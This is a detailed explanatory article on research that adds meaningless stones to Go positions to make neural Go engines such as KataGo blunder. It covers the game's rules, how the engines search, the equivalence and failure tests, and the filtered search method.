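# Go positions changed by meaningless stones, and the blunders they cause in strong neural engines

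## A position, two added stones and a losing move

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Since DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in 2017 by playing against itself, the strongest Go programs, called engines, have combined a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked whether changes that would not trouble a person could make such engines blunder. They took positions from game records, added one or two stones that did not affect who was winning, and looked for cases where an engine handled the original position well but made a serious mistake in the changed one. They tested four publicly available engines: KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF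 OpenGo and CGI.

Their results apply to the networks of that time. KataGo, for example, has continued training. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that from December 2022 KataGo's main training run included hand-written positions meant to fix a different weakness. Those positions are unrelated to added stones of this sort.

The 2022 paper opens with a position from a game AlphaGo Zero played against itself. It is Black's turn. KataGo, the strongest of the four engines, is allowed 50 simulations, so it can examine about 50 further positions before choosing a move. It plays E1, which kills a group of white stones. (Go players name a point by a letter for its column, counting from the left and skipping I, and a number for its row, counting from the bottom. E1 is on the bottom edge, fifth from the left.)

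Two stones are then added, one at B19, on the top edge eighteen rows above E1, and one at P1, ten columns to the right of E1. Neither changes Black's best move or chance of winning, yet KataGo, with the same 50 simulations, switches to E11. This move rescues four black stones but passes up the far more valuable white group, and Black will probably lose as a result. According to Lan and colleagues, even amateurs can see that E11 is the wrong move.

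### The rules that matter here

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in the corner. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a string and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's string by occupying its last liberty. Stones stay where they are played unless they are captured.

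A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is alive, meaning it is permanently safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, and the rules forbid playing a stone where it would have no liberties unless it captures something. A group that cannot make two eyes and is cut off by living enemy stones is dead, even if it still has several liberties, and the players take it off the board at the end. One move often decides whether a group lives or dies. The British Go Association's *How to Play* shows a black string with a single vital point inside it. If Black plays there, the string has two eyes and lives, and if White plays there, it dies. In the same way, a black stone at E1 kills the white group, so Black loses a great deal by playing elsewhere.

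A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under territory scoring, a player scores one for each empty point they surround and one for each prisoner they take. Under area scoring, which KataGo's training games used, a player scores one for each point they occupy or surround. White, who moves second, receives a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points.

Adding a stone to an area that already belongs securely to Black can leave the score unchanged. Under area scoring, an extra black stone there makes no difference because the point already counted for Black. An extra white stone there is dead and is removed at the end, so the point still counts for Black. Under territory scoring, each added stone loses its player one point, because the black stone fills a point that would have counted and the white stone becomes a prisoner. Adding one of each colour therefore leaves the difference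 in score unchanged. The British Go Association's rules require players to hand over a stone when they pass, so under those rules a wasted move and a pass have the same effect on the score.

Even a stone far from the fighting can matter because of the ko rule. In some shapes, called ko, the two players could capture and recapture a single stone forever, so the rules forbid retaking at once. The player who wants the stone back must first play somewhere else, ideally with a threat so large that the opponent has to answer it. A ko in one corner can therefore depend on threats in the opposite corner, and a stone that looks idle might supply or remove one. For this reason Lan and colleagues had a stronger engine, which they call the examiner, check the effect of every stone they added.

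### How the engine arrives at a move

Given a position, KataGo's neural network outputs a value and a policy, among other things. The value is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that the player to move will win, so a value of 0.3 means that player is losing by the network's estimate. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move, with high probabilities for moves rated as strong. These outputs are good by human standards even without search. AlphaGo Zero's network alone played at about the level of a human professional.

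The search refines the network's output. It builds a tree from the current position, branching into possible moves, replies, replies to the replies and so on. Each simulation starts at the root and walks down the tree. At each position, it picks the move with the best combination of average result in earlier simulations and a bonus, which is larger for moves the policy rates highly and shrinks as a move is tried more often. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages of all the moves that led there. When the simulation budget runs out, the engine plays, roughly speaking, the move with the most simulations.

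The search uses the policy to choose which moves to examine and the value to judge the resulting positions. This is efficient when the policy is sensible, since a typical position offers 150 or more legal moves and most are hopeless. But the search may barely examine a good move if the policy gives it a tiny probability. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), which introduced KataGo, notes that if all the moves had the same value, the search would divide its simulations among them roughly in proportion to their policy probabilities. A hypothetical move with a probability of 1% would then get half a simulation out of 50 on average.

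After the two stones were added, the policy gave E1 such a low probability that the search did not examine the move thoroughly and could not discover how good it was in 50 simulations.

Fifty simulations is a small search. During KataGo's main training run, Wu had the program choose most of its moves with quick searches of 100 positions, later 200, and the rest with full searches of 600, later 1,000. He also notes that a search with too few simulations usually stays close to the policy it started from. Lan and colleagues defend their choice by pointing to MuZero, a later DeepMind program that was already superhuman at Go with 50 simulations per move. An engine can be far stronger than any person with a search this small and still rely heavily on its initial policy, as KataGo does in this example. The example doesn't show that KataGo would fail on the same board with a longer search.

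### Adversarial examples, and why Go is an awkward place to look for them

Researchers call an input like the altered board an adversarial example. It is an input that a system normally handles correctly, changed slightly so that its meaning stays the same to a person but the system's output changes completely. The idea comes from image recognition. In 2017, researchers put stickers on a Stop sign that drivers would still have recognized. The stickers looked like ordinary graffiti but were arranged to fool the vision systems of self-driving cars, according to Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* (2022).

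In text the change is usually a word. Lan and colleagues give the sentence "This movie had terrible acting" and replace "terrible" with "awful". A program that sorts film reviews ought to treat the two alike, and if it marked the first as hostile and the second as friendly, the second would be an adversarial example. (The pair is only an illustration; they don't report a program that fails on it.)

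Such failures are easier to find with images than with text. Researchers usually allow only changes in pixel brightness too small for people to notice, so the picture still shows the same thing. Because brightness varies smoothly, they can calculate from the network itself which way to nudge each pixel to push the output towards a mistake. In text, readers can see that a word has changed, and a word can't be adjusted slightly the way brightness can. But people can agree on which words are synonyms, and readers can judge whether the program got the sentence right.

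Go has the difficulties of text, and stones, unlike words, have no synonyms. Moving a stone by one point may turn a living group into a dead one, so Lan and colleagues only add stones and never swap one for another. An added stone is always visible, so "too small to notice" can't be the test for a meaningless change.

The input is also discrete. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, takes a position as 17 grids of zeros and ones covering the latest eight states of the board, and a point either has a black stone on it or does not. The standard method for images relies on tiny adjustments to the input, so it cannot be used here. The alternative is to try candidate stones, but a single position with 150 open points allows more than 22,000 ways to add one black stone and one white one.

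An image classifier answers in one pass, but a Go engine also searches ahead, so it may find the right move even when its network's first suggestion is poor. With unlimited simulations, it would eventually always find the best move. A position that misleads the network may therefore not make the engine blunder.

The last difficulty, and the one most peculiar to Go, is that people struggle to judge a superhuman engine's moves. Any passer-by can correct a program that misreads a Stop sign, but when such an engine plays a strange move, the obvious explanation is that it has found something the onlooker missed. Lan and colleagues write in one version of their introduction that humans cannot serve as the oracle for these engines, so even a real mistake might go unrecognised. In a complicated middle game, people often cannot tell who is ahead, let alone whether a given move lost the lead.

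### Three conditions

They therefore searched only for mistakes that a much weaker player, the verifier, could confirm. The verifier can be a person or a program. For a given original position and an engine to test, called the target, the altered position must meet three conditions.

The altered position must be very close to the original. Lan and colleagues measure closeness by the number of added moves and allow at most two. These can be one black stone and one white stone, or one stone and a pass, and either way the same player is to move as before. The example has two added stones, and it is still Black's turn.

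The changed position must also mean the same thing as the original. Just as an altered image must still show the same object, an altered Go position must leave the same player winning by the same margin, and a weaker player must be able to confirm this. The choice of added stones matters here, because a modest player who can't estimate Black's winning chances can often see that a stone at B19 gains nothing for the side that played it.

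Finally, the target must perform correctly on the original position and wrongly on the altered one, and the weaker player must be able to recognise the error. The target's performance on the original position matters because every engine misjudges some positions, and an error on a position it would have misjudged anyway is not evidence that the added stones caused it. KataGo found the killing move, E1, on the original board, so the two added stones caused its mistake.

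Having both boards also helps a person judge the move. Someone who saw only the second board might wonder whether E11 has some hidden merit. With the first board for comparison, they can instead ask whether killing the white group matters more than saving four stones, and the engine has already chosen the killing move there.

How strict these conditions are depends on who verifies the example. A professional could confirm fairly subtle errors but a beginner only gross ones, and Lan and colleagues note that examples become harder to find as the verifier gets weaker. They could not have a person check every candidate, so they turned the conditions into numerical tests that a program could run, and had human players check a sample afterwards. The second condition took the most work to turn into a test, because nobody can look up the true value of a Go position.

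## How the equivalence of two positions was judged

Lan and colleagues used the judgement of a stronger engine, the examiner, in place of a position's true value. The examiner is KataGo with its 40-block network (a block is a set of layers) and 800 simulations per position, sixteen times as many as KataGo had in the opening example. After its search, the examiner assigns the value V(s) to the position in the game record, s, and V(s′) to the altered position, s′.

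### The tests an altered position had to pass

The added stones go into the game record as two extra moves at the end, one of them a pass when only one stone is added, so the same player is always to move in s and s′. Otherwise the two values would describe different players' chances.

The examiner's values for the two boards must also be close:

|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1

For two positions to count as equivalent, the examiner's values for them can differ by at most 0.1. If it gives Black 0.85 on the original board, it has to give Black between 0.75 and 0.95 on the altered one. After trying several limits, Lan and colleagues chose 0.1, which has no special significance in the theory of Go, because it led to results that people found easier to understand.

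Each added stone must be meaningless on its own as well. To test a stone a, the program places it on the original board and has the opponent pass. If the stone belongs to the player who is not on turn, the program has the player on turn pass first. Calling the resulting position F(s, a), the requirement is

|V(s) − V(F(s, a))| ≤ 0.1

If both players had passed, the board would still be s, so the formula tests whether playing the stone was worth any more than passing. In the one-stone test, it is the same as the previous formula, because F(s, a) is the altered position. In the two-stone test, it excludes pairs of stones whose effects cancel out. For example, a black stone that wins one corner and a white stone that wins another might leave Black's chances unchanged, but a modest player would struggle to work that out.

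Both formulas compare winning chances, not points. In an example from Lan and colleagues, an added white stone at J3 can capture a black stone at J2. White gains a little, but not enough to affect who wins, so the stone counts as meaningless. The formulas also don't take into account which move is best, although the conference version of the paper by Lan and colleagues describes the added stones as leaving both the win rate and the best move unchanged.

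The last requirement limits where the stones may go. Besides a value and a policy, KataGo's network outputs a number between −1 and 1 for every point on the board, predicting who will own that point when the game ends. Wu trained this output on the final boards of KataGo's games against itself. Lan and colleagues use 1 for Black and −1 for White, and they allow a stone only on a point that scores above 0.8 or below −0.8. If every point ends up with one player or the other, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 90% chance that Black will own the point and a 10% chance that White will (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8).

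Lan and colleagues required the added stones to lie in one player's territory because most meaningless stones turned out to lie there anyway, and people recognise such stones faster. Networks without search failed somewhat more often without this rule, so it makes failures harder to find. It also seems to make the comparison cleaner. The program consulted the examiner about an altered board only when the target's answer there already looked wrong. When the program looked for losing moves by KataGo's network in games from the finals of the LG Cup, a professional tournament, this happened on about 24 of every 1,000 altered boards without the rule and about 2 of every 1,000 with it. Lan and colleagues suggest that stones inside territory are more stable, so a jump in the target's output is more likely to come from an error by the target than from a real difference in the position.

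Running the full search of 800 simulations for every candidate stone would have taken too long, so the program first checked the value from the examiner's network without any search. It ran the full search only if that quick value contradicted the stone's current status. Because all stones started out as meaningless, a stone whose quick value stayed within 0.1 passed without a search. The comparison between s and s′ always used the full search, so a stone wrongly passed by the quick check could still fail there.

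### The hint

The examiner's network guides its search just as the target's does, so the added stones might mislead the examiner too. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that it gives Black 0.90 on the original board, where Black has a killing move. On the altered board its policy gives that move a tiny probability, so the search neglects it and V(s′) comes out at 0.35. The gap is 0.55, and the program would discard the pair as not equivalent, even though the positions are equivalent and the examiner has misjudged the altered board.

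Lan and colleagues therefore give the examiner a hint. They take the examiner's best move on the original board, a*, play it on the altered board, and have the examiner evaluate the result, written T(s′, a*). It is now the opponent's turn, so this value is the opponent's chance of winning, and one minus it is the first player's chance. The corrected value of the altered board is

max(V(s′), 1 − V(T(s′, a*)))

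The larger number can be used because a player may choose any legal move, so a position is worth at least as much as any one of its continuations. In the made-up case, the examiner might give White 0.08 once the killing move is on the board. One minus 0.08 is 0.92, which is larger than 0.35 and only 0.02 away from the original 0.90, so the program keeps the pair. For single stones, the program applied the same idea more simply, by comparing the two boards after a* had been played on both.

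The hint matters most when the examiner runs on the target's own network. Both then start from the same distorted policy, and the examiner's longer search of 800 simulations may not correct it. Without the hint, the program would discard the failures severe enough to survive a long search. Lan and colleagues note that with the hint, the method can find failures even in an engine that serves as its own examiner.

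But the hint can only raise a value. Suppose an added white stone rescues the white group, so that a* no longer kills it, and the examiner overlooks this and still gives Black 0.90. Taking the maximum leaves the 0.90 in place, and the program accepts the two positions as equivalent although Black is winning one and losing the other. If the target then correctly rated the second board as lost, the program would record a failure.

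The hint also covers only one move. If Black's win after a* depends on a second surprising move a few turns later, the examiner may miss that move and give too low a value. The program would then discard a genuine failure, making the count of failures too low. Lan and colleagues point out that one could force the examiner to consider more moves, or whole sequences. More hints of this kind would not correct the overcount caused by an overlooked rescue, because they can only raise the value.

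### Equivalence that needs no judge

Some changes to a Go position leave its value exactly the same. The rules don't depend on direction, so the best play and the winner are the same in all eight orientations produced by rotating the board in quarter turns or reflecting it. Placing the same stones in a different order also leaves the value unchanged, provided that neither game involves captures or a ko that would make the order matter. These changes still alter the network's input. KataGo's network receives the locations of the last five moves, so two identical boards with different histories can produce different outputs.

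In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested chess programs with exact changes of this kind. They rotated and reflected positions without pawns or castling, where direction has no meaning, and also swapped the two sides' pieces. They point out that the Go study needs a person or a stronger model as judge, whereas they wanted a test for when no better judge exists. If a program gives two exactly equivalent boards different values, at least one value is wrong, but the test doesn't show which. Rotating a board also can't reveal whether an irrelevant stone distracts the program.

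Their tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that, like KataGo, combines a neural network with tree search, also give a rough idea of whether 0.1 is a sensible tolerance. They had the engine score 200,000 pawnless positions in several orientations and recorded the largest disagreement for each position. It exceeded 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and 0.25 in 0.6%. The engine's scores run from −1 to 1, so the Go tolerance of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, corresponds to a gap of 0.2. The chess engine would therefore have exceeded the Go tolerance in between 0.6% and 6.1% of cases, even though only the orientation changed. Gaps as large as 0.5 on the Go scale occurred in fewer than 0.01% of cases. Pawnless chess is very different from Go and the engine examined only 400 positions per search, but the figures suggest that a much stricter tolerance would have rejected many equivalent pairs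 because of noise in the judging engine's scores.

Similar tests of language models have not all used exactly equivalent positions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped chess positions. In 223 of their 500 rotated pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not. They treated those pairs as equivalent because the chess engine Stockfish gave both boards nearly the same score, much as Lan and colleagues did.

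### A stone inside territory that is provably safe

Adding a stone never produces an exactly equivalent position, as rotating the board does, but in some parts of the board an enemy stone can be proved to achieve nothing locally. In 1976, David Benson published an algorithm that finds groups the opponent cannot capture even with unlimited consecutive moves. For Black, it starts with all the black strings and all the regions that black stones enclose. A region is vital to a string if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that string. The algorithm removes every string with fewer than two vital regions, then every region with a removed string on its border, and repeats until nothing more is removed. The remaining strings are unconditionally safe.

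For example, a black group in the top right corner has stones at T18, S18, R18, Q18, P18, P19 and S19 and is surrounded by living white stones. The seven stones form one string. They enclose the corner point T19 and, separately, the two adjacent points R19 and Q19. All three empty points are liberties of the string, so it has two vital regions and passes Benson's test.

If a white stone is added at R19, it has one liberty, at Q19. White can't play there next, because the two white stones would have no liberties while the black string would still have one at T19. White can't play at T19 either, for the same reason. The white stone is dead, as Benson's algorithm had already guaranteed, because the guarantee covers any number of extra white moves.

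The algorithm assumes that Black does nothing, but Black can damage its own group by playing inside it. A black stone at Q19 is harmless because it leaves two eyes, at T19 and R19. A black stone at T19 fills an eye and leaves only the two-point space at R19 and Q19. That space is one eye, so White can capture the whole group.

The effect on the score depends on the rules. According to the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules*, Japanese rules use territory scoring, and most other rule sets use area scoring. Before any change, the corner is worth ten points to Black under area scoring (seven stones and three empty points) and three under territory scoring.

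| Added stone | Black's group | Change under area scoring | Change under territory scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| White at R19 | Alive | None | Black gains 1 (a prisoner) |
| Black at Q19 | Alive | None | Black loses 1 (a filled point) |
| Black at T19 | Dead | 20 points in White's favour | 21 points in White's favour |

The examiner's value separates the last two rows. The ownership rule passes a black stone at either point, because on the original board T19 belongs to Black as surely as Q19 does. If the game is close, losing 20 points turns a win into a loss, and the program rejects the stone. If Black is 50 points ahead, Black still wins, and the stone may pass as meaningless even though it killed seven stones. One of the shortcuts in the search also relies on the assumption that an extra stone never hurts the side that owns it. Lan and colleagues say that their assumptions hold in most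 positions, but filling one's own eye is an exception.

KataGo's network receives a map of the areas that are proven safe in Benson's sense, and in the training games Wu counted dead stones inside those areas as captured. Elsewhere, a player had to capture dead stones before the end of the game, or they counted for the opponent. So an added white stone in Black's unproven territory does not lower Black's final score, as long as Black captures it.

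If Lan and colleagues had allowed stones only in proven territory, they would have had few points to place them on. Niu and Müller, in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, ran Benson's algorithm on the final positions of 31 amateur games, and it proved only 16.9% of the points safe. It proved 13.6% safe in 27 finished games by a Chinese professional. The share must be lower earlier in a game, when the borders are still open.

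Niu and Müller's own program proved about half of the points safe in the same positions, but it lets the defender answer every attacking move, and that notion of safety is too weak when stones are added. For example, a black group whose only eye space is four empty points in a row is safe under normal play, because if White takes one of the two middle points, Black takes the other and has two eyes. But if the two-stone test puts a white stone on one middle point and a black stone elsewhere, and it is White's turn, White can take the second middle point and kill the group. White has in effect moved there twice in a row, and only Benson's stricter guarantee allows for that.

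### How a harmless-looking stone can matter

Even when a stone doesn't affect whether any nearby group lives, it can affect distant parts of the board. In a capturing race, two neighbouring groups without enough room for two eyes each try to capture the other first, and the outcome depends on their liberties. With five liberties against four, the group with five wins even if the other side moves first. If a stone occupies one of the five, the race becomes four against four, and whoever moves first wins. An extra stone in territory that the network rates as secure can take away an outside liberty, and a player's own stone can do this as easily as the opponent's.

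A ladder is a chase in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a string, and each escape leaves the string with so few liberties that it can be threatened again. The chase usually runs diagonally to the edge of the board, where the string dies. If a stone of the fleeing player's colour stands in the ladder's path, the string connects to it and escapes. That stone may be ten or fifteen lines from where the ladder begins, and otherwise dead. KataGo's network receives information about ladders as input, which helps the examiner notice such cases. But Lan and colleagues list ladders, along with very long groups, among the patterns known to confuse Go engines in ordinary positions, so the examiner may be least reliable where an added stone is most likely to matter.

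Adding the two stones can also lift a ko ban. Suppose White has just captured a stone in a ko and it is Black's turn. On the original board, Black may not retake at once. On the altered board, two more moves have been played since the capture, so the ban has expired and Black may retake. The stones have the same effect as a ko threat and its answer, wherever they stand, even in territory that Benson's algorithm had proven safe. If the ko is worth a lot, the examiner's value should change by more than 0.1 and the program should drop the pair, but if the ko is worth little, the pair may pass.

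### Did the stones change something after all?

Some of the paired positions surely differ slightly in value, since the tolerance allows it, but the difference is too small to explain the target engine's failures. Lan and colleagues counted an error as a failure only if it was at least 0.5. The examiner's values for the original and altered boards differ by at most 0.1. So if the target's value for the altered board is 0.5 away from the examiner's, it is at least 0.4 away from the examiner's value for the original board.

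The tolerance does not affect the size of the error when the target plays a losing move, because the examiner compares that move with the best play on the same altered board. A move that gives away half of the winning chances there is a blunder whatever the added stones did. Equivalence matters only for the claim that the stones caused the blunder, and for whether a weaker player can recognise the blunder by looking at the original position.

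A gap of 0.5 could also come from an error by the examiner. The same program decides whether the two positions are equivalent and whether the target made a mistake, and when the target is KataGo, the examiner and the target may use the same network. An error they share hides a failure but doesn't produce a false one, because if both give 0.9 to a lost position, the program records nothing. A false failure requires the examiner to be wrong where the target is right. If the target is the examiner's own network without search, a false failure would mean that 800 simulations had made the judgement worse. If the target is one of the other three engines, it would mean that a weaker engine had judged the position better than KataGo, which won more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero when both used 800 simulations.

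The examiner's playing strength is not enough to ensure that its judgments are reliable, because the program searches for disagreements. Each game offers an average of about 600,000 altered positions. If the examiner were badly wrong about just one in 100,000, there would be about six such positions per game, and the search would tend to find them.

As a precaution, Lan and colleagues left out original positions where the examiner's network alone and its full search disagreed by more than 0.1, which removes many of the boards that are difficult for the examiner. For losing moves, they also required the examiner to rate the good move as good and the bad move as bad on the original board, where no added stone could distort its rating. Amateur players who looked at a sample agreed that most of the added stones were meaningless, which is evidence independent of KataGo.

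They don't report a check against a second judge, such as a different engine or KataGo with a much longer search. They could also have used the board's symmetries for a test that takes little compute. The program could have shown the examiner each altered position in all eight orientations and discarded any position whose value changed by more than the tolerance, since at least one of those values must be wrong.

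## What counted as a blunder, and how the search found one

In each altered position, the program checked the target engine for one of two errors. In a value failure, the engine badly misjudges who is winning. In a policy failure, it chooses a losing move. Lan and colleagues call the searches for these errors a value attack and a policy attack. An engine can make one error without the other, since it may badly misjudge who is ahead and still play the right move.

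### Value failures

V is the examiner's value, as before, and a small v is the target's. For a network without search, v is the network's own output, and for an engine that searches, it is the value after the search. The altered position s′ is a value failure if

|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv

The target has to be roughly right about the original board, with an error of at most 0.15, and badly wrong about the altered one, with an error of at least η_adv. Most experiments set η_adv to 0.5 or 0.7, and one harsher test of KataGo's network set it to 0.9. Lan and colleagues chose the 0.15 limit together with the 0.1 tolerance for treating two boards as equivalent.

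Because both ratings lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.5 means that the target and the examiner favour different players, or that one of them rates the position as exactly even. An error of 0.7 means that one gives the player to move a chance of 30% or less and the other gives 70% or more. A position that the examiner rates as even can therefore never produce a value failure at 0.7.

The target's value must also change between the two boards, but the change can be smaller than the threshold because the tolerances can add up. In an invented example, the examiner gives Black 0.80 on the original board and 0.90 on the altered one, while the target gives 0.65 and then 0.40. The target's error grows from 0.15 to 0.50, so this is a value failure, but its value drops by only 0.25. That is the smallest change possible at a threshold of 0.5, and at 0.7 the smallest is 0.45. Lan and colleagues argue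 that a person can easily tell the target is wrong, because it gives different values to two boards that should have the same one. The argument is stronger at 0.7, where a borderline case is harder to mistake for ordinary variation in the target's values.

### Policy failures

A changed move is not necessarily a mistake, since many Go positions have several good moves. The program therefore uses the examiner to rate the moves. Q(s, m) is the examiner's estimate of the winning chances of the player to move if they play m in position s. Call the target's move on the original board m and its move on the altered board m′. (For a network without search, the move is the one with the highest policy probability.) A policy failure requires

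|Q(s, m) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |Q(s′, m′) − V(s′)| ≥ η_adv

V is the value with good play, so the difference between V and Q is how much value the move loses. The old move may lose at most 0.15, and the new one must lose at least 0.5 or 0.7.

When searching for policy failures, the program skips any position where V(s) is below η_adv, because a player can't lose more value than the position has. At a threshold of 0.7, this search covers only positions where the player to move is well ahead. Value failures can also occur in lost positions, when the target evaluates a loss as a win.

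These conditions rely entirely on the examiner's ratings, and a weaker player might still not be able to see that m′ is bad. But Lan and colleagues noticed that when they also showed people the old move, most of the mistakes became obvious at once. They therefore added two restrictions:

|Q(s′, m) − V(s′)| ≤ 0.1 and |Q(s, m′) − V(s)| ≥ η_adv

The first ensures that the old move is still good on the altered board, and the second that the new move would already have been bad on the original board.

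In the opening example, m is E1 and m′ is E11. The paper doesn't give the examiner's ratings for these moves, but invented ones show how the conditions fit together:

| Black's winning chances, by the examiner | Original board | Altered board |
|---|---|---|
| With good play | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| After E1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| After E11 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

E1 loses 0.01 and E11 loses 0.65, so this is a policy failure at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. These losses are the same on both boards, so a person can compare the two moves on the original board, without the extra stones.

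The second restriction leaves out some real blunders. Suppose an added white stone takes a liberty from a black string without changing Black's best move, and Black's engine then plays a move that would have been fine with that liberty but now loses the string. The program doesn't count this move because it is a mistake only on the altered board. To confirm the mistake, a person would have to work out what difference the missing liberty makes. The program does count a blunder in which the engine answers a meaningless stone inside its own territory while something large is at stake elsewhere, because that answer would usually have wasted the turn on the original board too.

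The paper is inconsistent about the first restriction. The main text limits the old move's loss on the altered board to 0.1, as above, but the algorithm in the appendix limits it to 0.15. The paper doesn't specify which limit the experiments used. The difference matters little for checking the result, because even under the looser limit, the old move is better than the new one by at least 0.35 on the altered board.

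### Working backwards through a game

One mistake can lose a game, so Lan and colleagues count a game as a success for the search as soon as the program finds a single failure in it. The program first tries adding single stones throughout the game and moves on to pairs only if that doesn't work. For value failures with two added stones, it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the final position of the game.
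2. Compare the target's value with the examiner's. If they differ by more than 0.15, skip to step 6.
3. List the meaningless stones for this position, with black and white ones separate.
4. Add one stone from each list and run the target on the result.
5. If the target's value looks suspicious, run the examiner on the altered board. If the two boards are equivalent and the target's error is large enough, stop and report a failure. Otherwise, go on to the next pair.
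6. When there are no pairs left, go back one move in the game and repeat from step 2.

The search for policy failures differs mainly in step 2, where the program skips the position if the target's move loses more than 0.15 or if the player to move is already so far behind that a bad move could make little difference.

The program works backwards through a game and stops at the first failure it finds, so each reported failure comes from the latest position where it could find one. The reported examples therefore tend to come from late in the game. They can't show how many failures a game contains or whether failures are common in the opening.

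If an exhaustive search reaches the start of the game without finding a failure, there is none among the candidates it was allowed to consider, apart from any that its shortcuts missed. In some of their chess tests, Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which produces new candidates by varying promising earlier ones. It can find contradictory evaluations faster than random sampling, but if it finds none, that is weaker evidence that none exist than an exhaustive search would give.

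### Why the program starts at the end

Working backwards through the game reduces the computation needed to list the meaningless stones. If an extra stone gains territory in one position, that territory was probably still open one move earlier, so the stone would have gained something then too. Once the examiner finds that a stone matters, the program can usually leave it off the lists for all earlier positions.

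Lan and colleagues prove this under certain assumptions. Suppose it is Black's turn and an extra black stone, b, would improve Black's chances. White has just played a move, w. The proof has to show that b would also have improved Black's chances before White played w. It assumes that:

- the order of the moves doesn't matter, so playing b and then w gives the same position as playing w and then b;
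- an extra stone never lowers the winning chances of the player who owns it.

The paper refers to two assumptions but also lists a third, that w is White's best move whether or not b is on the board.

If w is White's best move, playing it doesn't change Black's chances. This is true without b on the board and, by the third assumption, with b as well. The order in which b and w are played doesn't affect the resulting board. So if b improves Black's chances after w, it improves them by the same amount before w. The second assumption is needed because a stone could otherwise matter by hurting its owner.

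As already mentioned, captures and ko are exceptions to the first assumption, and filling one's own eye is an exception to the second. The third assumption seems the most fragile. Suppose b threatens to kill a white group. Before w, it is White's turn, and White would defend the group instead of playing w, so b gains Black nothing and is meaningless. After w, it is Black's turn, and with b already on the board Black in effect gets two moves in a row and kills the group. The third assumption also fails whenever w was a mistake in the actual game, which happens often in amateur games.

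The printed algorithm partly allows for this. According to the main text, the program doesn't need to check a stone again once it has turned out to matter. In the appendix, however, the program still runs its quick check on that stone at each earlier position. If the quick check and then the full search both find that the stone has no effect there, the program puts it back on the list. Wrongly leaving a stone off the list may cause the program to miss a failure, but it can't cause it to report a false one.

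### The filter

Most of the search's computation goes into running the examiner on altered boards, which takes 800 simulations each time. For value failures, a short calculation shows that most of these runs are unnecessary.

Write η_eq for the equivalence tolerance of 0.1. If an altered position is a value failure, then |v(s′) − V(s′)| is at least η_adv and |V(s) − V(s′)| is at most η_eq. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two numbers is never more than the distance travelled by going through a third:

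|v(s′) − V(s′)| ≤ |v(s′) − V(s)| + |V(s) − V(s′)|

The left side is at least η_adv and the last term is at most η_eq, so

|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ η_adv − η_eq

Every value failure must therefore have a target value on the altered board that is at least 0.4 away from the examiner's value for the original board, or 0.6 away when the threshold is 0.7. The program already has V(s) from step 2, and computing v(s′) takes only one run of the target. If the distance is too small, the program can discard the candidate without running the examiner. The calculation holds for any value of V(s′), including one corrected by the hint.

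The following candidates, with invented numbers, all come from one original position with V(s) = 0.80. The threshold is 0.5, so the filter requires a distance of at least 0.4.

| Candidate | Target's value v(s′) | Distance from 0.80 | Examiner's value V(s′) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.25 | Not needed | Rejected by the filter |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 | Value failure |
| C | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.78 | Error too small (0.43) |
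| D | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Not equivalent to the original |

Candidate A uses no examiner time. For B, the examiner's values for the two boards differ by only 0.04, and the target's value for the altered board differs from the examiner's by 0.56, so B meets both conditions. C and D pass the filter and then fail the full check. In D, the target's change in value was correct because the added stones hurt the player to move. The filter never discards a value failure, but it lets through some candidates that are not failures.

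For policy failures, the program filters candidates using one of the added restrictions. It runs the examiner on the altered board only if the target's new move would have been a blunder on the original board. If the target still plays its old move, the program rejects the candidate, because that move loses at most 0.15 on the original board. The program can also reuse the examiner's rating of a move on the original board for every altered version in which the target picks that move. The original board has only about 150 legal moves, so it needs at most that many ratings, even though there may be thousands of altered versions.

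### How much work this saved

Lan and colleagues estimate how much computation a brute-force search would take, assuming a game of about 300 moves with about 150 possible moves in each position. Checking each possible stone with 800 simulations would take 300 × 150 × 800, or 36 million, evaluations by the examiner's network. After the exclusions already described, an average game also has about 600,000 altered positions, or around 2,000 for each position in the game. This is roughly the number of ways to pair one of 45 black stones with one of 45 white stones. Running the examiner on all the altered positions would take another 480 million evaluations per game.

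The filter removed more than 99% of the altered positions. To measure the saving, Lan and colleagues compared their method with one that runs the examiner on every position the target has evaluated:

speed-up ≈ (n_target × 800) / (n_target + n_examiner × 800)

Here n_target is the number of positions the target evaluated, and n_examiner is the number the examiner evaluated. In the search for policy failures by KataGo's network at a threshold of 0.7, n_target averaged 231,895 and n_examiner averaged 707. Brute force would have needed about 186 million network evaluations, while the filtered search needed about 800,000, making the filtered search 232 times faster. Both figures cover only the candidates the program reached before it stopped, not all 600,000.

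The paper reports this speed-up for 16 combinations of engine, type of failure and threshold, and 11 of them are above 100. The smallest speed-ups, 14 and 15, are for value failures by CGI's network. The program found such a failure after about 40 candidates on average, so there was little work to save. In NoGo, a game played with Go stones in which captures are illegal, the filtered search was 307 times faster than brute force.

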